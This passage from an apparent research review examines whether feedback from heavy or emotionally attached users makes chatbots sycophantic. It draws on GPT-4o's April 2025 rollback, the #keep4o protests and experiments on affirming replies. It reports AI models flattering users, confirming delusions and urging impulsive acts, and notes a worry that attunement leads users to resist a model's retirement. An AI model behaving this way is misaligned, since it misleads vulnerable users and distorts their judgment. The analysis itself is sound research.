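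The amount of use does not show how emotionally invested a user is. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use can be using a chatbot for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

Someone who comes to a chatbot for comfort and rates warm replies highly affects the training data in the same way whether or not a psychologist would call the bond attachment. But to measure how much such people contribute to the data, researchers have to identify them, and they would get the wrong answer from a scale that doesn't distinguish them from programmers who depend on chatbots.

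### The missing count of ratings per user

None of these studies reports how the number of ratings per user varied with activity or emotional reliance. The closest is a classroom study, *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom*, in which Hellas, Leinonen and Leppänen (2024) gave students on three computing courses in Finland a chatbot based on GPT-4. Of the 214 students whose use they analysed, 18 wrote more than half the messages. The chatbot asked for a rating from one to five stars after every dialogue.

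Hellas and colleagues say that the most enthusiastic students dominate the ratings. Someone who tries the chatbot once and finds it useless leaves a single low score, while a happy heavy user might leave hundreds of high ones. They do not report how many ratings each student gave, but their totals for each course allow a rough comparison.

| Course | Students who used the chatbot | Messages per student | Ratings per student | Ratings per 100 messages |
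|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering with language models | 59 | 100 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Web software development | 135 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 22 |
| Device-agnostic design | 24 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 35 |

Students on the software engineering course sent about 12 times as many messages as those on the web course but gave only about four times as many ratings. If individuals on a large service differed in the same way, heavy users who made up 2 percent of all users would send 20 percent of the messages and supply 8 percent of the ratings. They would still be overrepresented in the ratings, but less than in the messages.

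This comparison is only suggestive. The courses differed in more than the amount of use, since the first was for working software engineers, who were told to use the chatbot. The low rate per message may also reflect the design, because a chatbot that asks for one rating per dialogue collects few ratings per message when dialogues are long. A thumbs button on every reply could produce a different pattern. The students were also asking about code, so their ratings don't show how people who want comfort rate chatbots.

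There is even less evidence about emotionally invested users. Hearts on Meta AI clustered in conversations about bonding, but Han and colleagues counted replies, not people, so most of those hearts could have come from a few devoted users or from many users who gave one each. The claim that emotionally invested users give a disproportionate share of deliberate ratings is therefore an inference from how much some of them chat and where hearts appear. The link is more direct for automatic signals such as Chai's, because users produce more of them just by chatting more.

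OpenAI could probably determine whether heavy and emotionally invested users are overrepresented in ChatGPT feedback. In the 2025 study, it linked survey answers and classifier results to individual accounts, so it could also count the thumbs ratings from each account and compare heavy users with others. It would also need to report how many of those ratings it used in training, since a company may collect far more feedback than it uses.

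## GPT-4o's flattering update and the users who wanted the model kept, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI then published two explanations of how user feedback had contributed, without describing which users had given it. When the company removed GPT-4o altogether in August, the model's admirers got it back through public protest rather than through ratings.

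### An update that did well in tests

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in a single model. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its second explanation, dated 2 May, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

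Two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings are added at half the weight of the primary signal, flattery gains 1.5 points and loses 2, so the honest reply wins. If the primary signal's penalty for flattery is halved instead, the honest reply still wins by 1 point. With both changes, flattery gains 1.5 points and loses only 1, so the flattering reply wins.

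ChatGPT's memory of users may have made the flattery worse. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory increased sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, notes about users allowed a model to single out the exploitable ones. The April model seems to have flattered people much more indiscriminately. According to The New York Times, when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. This looks more like the general lowering of standards that Zhang and colleagues produced when their model could not see what each user wanted.

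Before the release, OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the process did not yet include the company's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

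OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

That earlier version had a milder form of the same problem. The Times identifies it as a late March update known inside OpenAI as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

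*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, let users choose among several default personalities, and explore ways of bringing "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. The second explanation added sycophancy tests before each release and a rule that personality problems could block a release even when live tests looked good. OpenAI also promised to announce subtle changes. It had released the April update without much notice because it expected few people to see a difference.

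Some of these remedies could increase the influence of devoted users. OpenAI said it might introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase for people who wanted to test models and give feedback before release, and enthusiasts are the most likely to volunteer. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a momentary reaction, but, as with Replika's questions about mood, people who have stopped using the product can't report how satisfied they were.

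### Return visits and the choice of version

In its explanations, OpenAI did not say how much usage patterns influenced its decision to release the update. The Times reported more detail in a November 2025 investigation, for which it interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Despite some internal opposition, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had brought in an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

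Engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the live test that followed, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, but the company released it.

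Return visits therefore counted in HH's favour, but they may not have been decisive. Users also preferred HH's replies, and the Times does not report how much weight the company gave each result.

Whether a measure like this favours heavy users depends on how a company calculates it. One common method is to calculate the share of one day's visitors who return the next day. Suppose a test has 100 participants. On any day, 90 of them each have a 10 percent chance of opening the app, and the other ten each have a 90 percent chance. A new version then annoys the 90 occasional users, whose chance falls to 8 percent, but makes no difference to the ten frequent users.

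| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional users who visit on an average day | 9 | 7.2 |
| Frequent users who visit on an average day | 9 | 9 |
| Visitors who come back the next day | 9 | 8.7 |
| Next-day return rate | 50% | 54% |

The return rate goes up even though nobody prefers the new version. Annoyed users visit less, so the people who were coming back anyway make up a larger share of each day's visitors. If a company instead measured the share of all 100 participants who opened the app on an average day, it would see a fall from 18 percent to 16 percent.

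That second method cannot detect increased use by people who already come every day. If OpenAI measured HH this way, the improvement must have come from people who had been skipping some days, which would be evidence against the heaviest users as the explanation.

A few people can more easily move averages based on messages. In the hypothetical service, five users send 200 messages a month and 95 send ten. If a new version leads the five to send 20 percent more messages and everyone else to send 10 percent fewer, the average per person rises by about 5 percent, even though 95 of the 100 users are chatting less. A pooled thumbs-up rate has the same weakness. OpenAI has not explained which of these methods it used.

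There is good evidence that user feedback helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI named thumbs ratings as a probable contributor, and the Times reports that the teams who examined what went into HH blamed the weight that training had given to exchanges users liked. The size of the contribution is unknown because OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal.

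It is not known how much heavy or emotionally invested users contributed to the update's flattery. OpenAI released no breakdown of ratings, preferences or return visits by how much people used ChatGPT or what they used it for. If most people like flattery a little, as experiments suggest, the feedback could have favored it even if each person had counted equally. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a comparison with a second reward model that gives each person's ratings equal total weight, which Chai's study also lacked.

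### Protest brings GPT-4o back

The people who complained about HH in April were OpenAI's most vocal users, according to the Times, and they wanted less flattery. In August, by contrast, a public campaign called for GPT-4o to be kept. GPT-5 had replaced it on 7 August 2025, after 451 days as ChatGPT's default, and most users lost access to the older model. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

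Petitions and testimonials appeared within hours. *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o as an optional older model. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says OpenAI did so within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers.

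These users could reach the person who decides by posting publicly, instead of submitting a thumbs rating that has to compete with millions of others before it changes a model. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, made on X over nine days in August. Of the 598 that were replies, 231 went to Altman's account.

A few people also did much of the protesting. The posts Lai collected came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28 percent of them. More than half of the accounts posted only once, and one posted 79 times. Wu's larger collection has 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, and covers 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026.

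Not all the protesters were emotionally invested users. In Lai's sample, about 27 percent of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13 percent described practical reliance on it, with some doing both. One person called its loss a huge blow to a creative business. Wu found 22,879 posts with an explicit reason for keeping the model and sorted the reasons with the help of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o.

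| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Its style of conversation and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| The lack of an equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. They are shares of posts, not people, so the most active accounts count for more.

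The campaign also influenced later models. In its retirement notice for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) says it restored the model after some paying users said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company says this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leading to changes in their personality, better support for creative work, and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. By then, most people used GPT-5.2. OpenAI has not commented as directly on the effect of heavy users' ratings.

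OpenAI also had business reasons to make its models warmer, and might have done it even if nobody had protested the loss of GPT-4o. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

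Some changes of this kind do not involve training. OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe an update on 22 January 2026 that made the default personality of one version of GPT-5.2 more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI did not attribute this update to the protests. But a company can respond to public pressure by editing a system prompt in a day, and a per-user cap on training feedback would not affect that edit.

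### Retirement and the 0.1 percent

A week after that update, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision when users objected. Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting partly because the newer model seemed cold.

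The Times put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in late 2025. If OpenAI calculated the 0.1 percent from a base of that size, about 800,000 people were choosing GPT-4o every day. The 6,270 accounts that posted under the hashtag over eight months would equal less than 1 percent of that number, so most people who deliberately chose the old model apparently never joined the campaign.

The figure also understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. The newer model was the default, so users had to select GPT-4o themselves. OpenAI had restored it for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), so the total included free users who couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it.

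Users who selected GPT-4o also did not always receive it. In September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who wanted GPT-4o for comfort were therefore the most likely to be switched away from it, and some may have stopped selecting it for that reason.

After the retirement, software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Four days later, the company withdrew the continually updated version that matched the one in ChatGPT, according to Wu. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025, so anyone who tried to rebuild a companion there was using an older model than the one they had lost. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, a replacement that the protests had helped to shape, from ChatGPT on 11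 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Grief after a change of personality

Surveys had already found that heavy users were slightly more likely to be upset by changes to ChatGPT's personality. A 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, examined how people reacted to such changes. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), the study analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums for Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after a major change to each product.

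In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Negative posts on the Replika forum rose from 13 to 38 percent of the total. After GPT-5 launched, negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20 to 33 percent. People on both forums said the chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20 percent of the posts expressing this loss on the Replika forum, and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

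These are percentages of posts, and an unpopular change also affects who posts. If a forum normally has 100 posts a day, 20 of them negative, 19 more complaints would raise the negative share to 33 percent without anyone else changing their mind. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users choose to take part and are more likely to be power users, and that the analysis detects language and does not diagnose anyone. He expects the average person to react less strongly than these users did.

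The team also asked active Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing their AI companion than at losing a favourite app, brand or car, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and a pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that the distress after both updates was concentrated among people who described losing an attachment figure, someone they turned to for safety and comfort.

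Users of other companies' chatbots have shown similar distress. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. On the related Reddit forums, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. The increases tended to be larger when the change cut off more of the relationship and when the company gave users less help with the transition.

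The cases that Do and colleagues studied are not typical of chatbot updates. Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, the researchers included a change only if news coverage or other records showed that users had reacted badly. Their results therefore describe what happens when an update upsets people, but can't show how often updates upset people.

### How much say attached users should have

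The protesters argued first that GPT-4o did them good. One wrote that it had saved them from anxiety and depression, and others described it as a source of calm or a place to feel at home. Research gives this claim some support. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study, texting a randomly chosen fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, but the people texting each other had first met briefly in person.

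Their second argument was about autonomy. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, calling this a basic right. Lai found claims about users' rights in 28 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15 percent of other posts, and in about half of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief were not significantly more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice, which suggests that the demand for a say was more than another way of expressing attachment.

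The protesters also said they knew better than OpenAI what helped them. One compared the company to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and insists they know what the child wants. Users are in the best position to report whether a conversation comforted them at the time, but they are less able to judge how their lives would have gone without the chatbot.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested that comparison by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use. Of the participants, 84 percent used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so few were probably seeking company from it.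 The experiment shows that using a chatbot can have harmful social effects that users did not intend, but it provides little evidence about people who rely on one for comfort and might have nobody else to turn to.

A more fundamental objection is that the model helped create users' preference for keeping it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If a company treats the resulting protest as feedback, it rewards the attunement that produced it. In a public post in November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would be gone soon. The staff member later deleted the post, which Wu quotes.

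Attachment alone is not enough to support this objection. People also defend good doctors and old friends, and valuing someone after long contact does not make their judgment worthless. De Freitas argues that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient, and that the danger lies in abrupt updates and in designs that exploit attachment, such as companions that plead with users not to leave. The circularity is a reason to look for evidence of benefit other than the wish to continue, such as how users are doing months later.

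The case against giving the most attached users control over a default depends more on how it affects other people than on whether those users are right about themselves. A default affects hundreds of millions of people who never asked for that personality, and some of them may be worse off with it. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases do not show what caused the crises, but a campaign to keep a validating model is unlikely to represent the people who had them. The campaign also leaves out people who stopped using ChatGPT because it flattered them.

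The number of people who use a model is not enough to decide whether to keep it either, because someone who depends on it every night has more at stake than someone who would not notice its replacement. OpenAI cited the 0.1 percent as a reason to retire GPT-4o, but a small group can be outvoted even when it has the most to lose, like the students who needed to hear about Pell Grants in the example by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Such a group's intense need is a good reason to accommodate it, though that does not mean everyone else should get the same chatbot.

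The protesters mostly wanted continued access to a model they already used, which did not require control over the default model. One of their slogans was "We don't need one model to rule them all." Handling the model's removal better would also have addressed some of their complaints. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when warned before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. OpenAI removed the model at GPT-5's launch in 2025, and gave about two weeks' notice before removing it again in 2026. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed how users' relationships with chatbots should end.

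Keeping old models available also has drawbacks. OpenAI said that retiring them allowed it to concentrate on the models most people use, and an option that harms some of the people who choose it is still unsafe even if others can avoid it. Offering separate personalities could also make feedback more lopsided. If a company trained a warm, companion-like version on ratings from the people who chose it, emotionally invested users might supply most of that feedback, much as on a companion app.

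## Which replies users approve of, 2025 to 2026

Extra feedback from heavy or emotionally invested users changes a model only if those users approve of different replies than other users do. If a lonely user and a busy programmer both press thumbs up when the chatbot says they are right, it makes no difference which of them rates more often.

Training on user feedback could make a chatbot sycophantic in two ways. A minority of users who want flattery may supply more than their share of the ratings (overcounting), or most users may like agreement (shared taste).

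### How to tell overcounting from shared taste

Suppose a group makes up a fraction p of users and supplies a fraction s of the feedback. On average, its members rate a flattering reply a points higher than a candid one, and everyone else rates it b points higher. In the pooled ratings, the flattering reply leads by

s·a + (1 − s)·b.

With one vote per person, it leads by p·a + (1 − p)·b. The difference between the two leads is

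(s − p) × (a − b).

Giving each user an equal vote therefore changes the result only if the group supplies more than its share of feedback and has different preferences from other users. The table uses the earlier example, in which 2 percent of users supply 38 percent of the ratings, and its preferences are invented.

| | Minority's preference for flattery (a) | Everyone else's (b) | Lead in pooled ratings | Lead with one vote per person |
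|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcounting only | +1 | −0.2 | +0.26 | −0.18 |
| Shared taste only | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Both | +1 | +0.5 | +0.69 | +0.51 |

If overcounting is the whole explanation, ratings should differ sharply between groups of users, and training with one vote per person should remove most of the flattery. If users' shared taste fully explains it instead, the groups should rate alike, so equal votes should change nothing.

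Neither Chai Research nor OpenAI has published a test of these predictions. The available evidence therefore comes from ratings of real conversations, in which people who rate more often have more influence on the results, and from experiments that count each participant once.

### Ratings of disempowering conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for exchanges that could undermine a person's own judgment. They call people disempowered if they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows this directly, so the team mostly measured the potential for it. They also looked for four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely, listed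 in the last four rows of the table. The rates come from a summary by Anthropic.

| Pattern | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions, in many areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |
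| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to Claude as an absolute authority | 1 in 3,900 |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on each pattern, from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's, a lenient test on a four-level scale.

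Conversations with more attachment or reliance generally had more potential for disempowerment. Attachment most often meant using Claude in place of a therapist, and romantic relationships were also common. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Some of the association may come from overlapping definitions, since a user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" shows both a distorted value judgment and deference to Claude.

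Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation. The pattern was consistent across topics, so differences in how generously people rate, for example, conversations about relationships and code cannot fully explain it.

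Users probably gave most of these ratings before they could know how the advice had turned out. Some conversations, however, contained signs that the user had already adopted a false belief or acted on Claude's advice. Approval was below average when users had, for example, sent a message Claude drafted or acted on its moral verdict. This comparison is partly circular, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for. Users who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they had not noticed the error. Asking for ratings later would therefore help with advice that people come to regret, but not with false beliefs they still hold.

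In their main analysis, Sharma and colleagues compared conversations rather than people, so the extra thumbs up could have come from a few attached users who were counted repeatedly or from many people who each enjoyed hearing that they were right. Most users in the flagged conversations had also asked for validation or instructions. Their approval shows that people who seek such replies like them, but not how others would have rated the same replies or how these users would have rated more candid ones.

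Attached users were probably too few to dominate Claude's ratings overall. The December sample contained about 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, or 0.28 percent of the total. Even if users rated those conversations ten times as often as others, they would make up less than 3 percent of all rated conversations. Attached users could still account for a large part of the ratings in the flagged conversations. Pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button also shares the whole conversation with Anthropic, which may discourage people from rating intimate conversations.

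Who gives feedback may also change over time. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during the year, as did signs of vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more open, more vulnerable people had begun to give ratings, or better models had led to fewer complaints about errors. Fewer complaints could raise the share considerably even if nobody became more vulnerable. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 600 others are complaints about errors, halving the complaints raises the share from 5 to about 7 percent.

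Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so the reward model neither favoured such replies, as users appeared to, nor selected against them.

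### Ordinary participants also like being told they are right

Experiments can show whether people outside the minority of heavy and emotionally invested users like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

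In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm the user's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove of them.

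After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot were 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes, where conviction rose by 43 to 62 percent and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21 to 28 percent.

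Each participant gave one set of ratings, so overcounting does not explain these results. A reward model trained on these ratings would still favour the affirming replies. As with most of the thumbs ratings on Claude, participants rated the replies before they could see any consequences for the relationship.

The preference for affirming replies held on average but was far from universal. In the live experiment, the affirming group rated quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the affirming group would have given a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59 percent of the time.

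The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the results may reflect dislike of criticism more than liking for praise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot and used a second model to remove validating language from its replies. In the study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the affirming one. It would therefore win a vote against either alternative, although 45 percent of participants preferred one of the other two.

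People who chose the affirming chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs up for such a reply may therefore reflect feeling understood, which a reward model could count as a judgment of quality.

### More flattery than usual is not more popular

Commercial chatbots already agree with users a great deal, and people do not seem to want more agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants stated which way they were leaning and then decided, either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, participants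 found it less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were also less willing to use it again (p < 0.10).

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two instructed to flatter, one mildly and one strongly. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But in a test where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, it was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the strongest flatterer.

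Participants did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one. But each task had only about 50 people per version, so the study was probably too small to detect a preference as slight as the one in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment.

The results look contradictory until one compares the alternatives that participants had.

| Study | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot | Which people favoured |
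|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | About as affirming as commercial models | Disapproving | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming | Neutral or challenging | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Instructed to put accuracy first | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Instructed to flatter | Ordinary | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Instructed to be more sycophantic | Ordinary | Less agreeable |

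People favoured an agreeable chatbot over a neutral or critical one, but gained nothing from flattery beyond the usual amount. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer close to the level of validation users like best. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that their standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. The tasks also differ between studies, and someone choosing an investment may want less reassurance than someone describing a quarrel with a sister.

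Shared taste could explain why feedback makes models agreeable, but it is a poorer explanation for flattery so heavy that ordinary users find it tiresome.

### Lonely, reliant and frequent users

Overcounting matters only if the people who supply extra feedback like flattery more than others do. There is little sign of this in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Participants' gender, agreeableness and use of AI were associated with how they rated the chatbot, but no trait significantly changed how much they preferred the affirming replies. Frequent raters who score every reply generously do not favour flattering replies over others.

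Ibrahim and colleagues checked for similar differences in two studies. In a study of 391 people, frequent AI users did not respond differently to the affirming chatbot in their ratings of its support. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, the affirming chatbot's main effects were no stronger for those with weak social networks or high prior trust in AI advice. Neither check covered the choice among three chatbots.

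Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least once a week were, if anything, less easily misled. Talking to the standard chatbot generally moved people away from their initial leaning, and it moved weekly users further. This suggests experienced users discount flattery, though they could still enjoy it.

None of these experiments specifically recruited people who depended on a chatbot, and a sample of the general public contains few such people. If 2 percent of the 800 people in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment were emotionally dependent on a chatbot, there would have been about eight in each condition. An estimate of their preference for flattery would have had a margin of error of about 1.4 points, three times the average effect, so even a very strong preference among them could have gone unnoticed.

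Loneliness also does not reliably predict who uses chatbots most. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 chatbot users aged 18 to 24 or 48 to 54. People who were lonelier or worried more about their close relationships were slightly more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans (correlations of 0.11 and 0.15, respectively), but they did not use chatbots more often or find them more comforting. The survey did not cover flattery.

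Interviews and online discussions show that some people in distress value sycophantic replies. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users mostly disliked ChatGPT's sycophancy, but some welcomed its validation as emotional support during a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for health and relationship advice, found that those who appreciated the agreeableness often lacked comparable support from other people. One transgender participant turned to a chatbot because finding affirmation elsewhere could be slow and disheartening.

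Others in the same study called chatbots "pandering" or "too pro-me". Two of them also valued chatbots as an affirming place to vent. The same person can therefore reward validation after a bad day and resent it when asking for advice, and averaging all their ratings would hide this difference.

In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of trust in emotional support from chatbots, 12 participants worried that AI tends to tell people what they want to hear. Some feared becoming dependent on a system that never challenged them, and one called instant feedback without judgment "sort of addicting". These fears may not show up in their ratings, since a person can give a comforting reply a thumbs up and still worry about relying on chatbots.

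### How both explanations can hold

The evidence that sycophancy reflects a taste most users share is much stronger than the evidence that it comes from overcounting heavy and emotionally invested users. Experiments that count each person once still find a preference for agreeable replies, and this preference does not seem to depend on loneliness or heavy use. Limiting each user's influence on feedback would therefore probably leave an ordinary amount of sycophancy. The evidence for overcounting is that some people use chatbots much more than others, along with reports that some distressed users especially value validation. No study has compared how emotionally reliant users and other users rate the same replies.

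Overcounting could still make a model more sycophantic than most people want. Imagine a scale of agreeableness from 0 to 10 on which the most useful replies are at 4, most people's favourite level is 6, and a devoted 2 percent prefer 9. If everyone's approval falls with the square of the distance from their favourite, training on average approval leads to the weighted average of the favourites. With one vote per person, that is

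0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 6 ≈ 6.1.

If the devoted users supply 38 percent of the ratings, it is

0.38 × 9 + 0.62 × 6 ≈ 7.1.

In this example, the model ends up about three points too agreeable. Giving each user an equal vote would remove one of those points, and the other two come from what most people like. If the devoted users preferred 6 like everyone else, equal votes wouldn't make the model any less agreeable.

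The April 2025 update to GPT-4o could be an example of such an excess, since it did well in live tests and then drew complaints. But the same thing could happen if users had similar tastes and liked flattery in a brief test but found it annoying after a few days.

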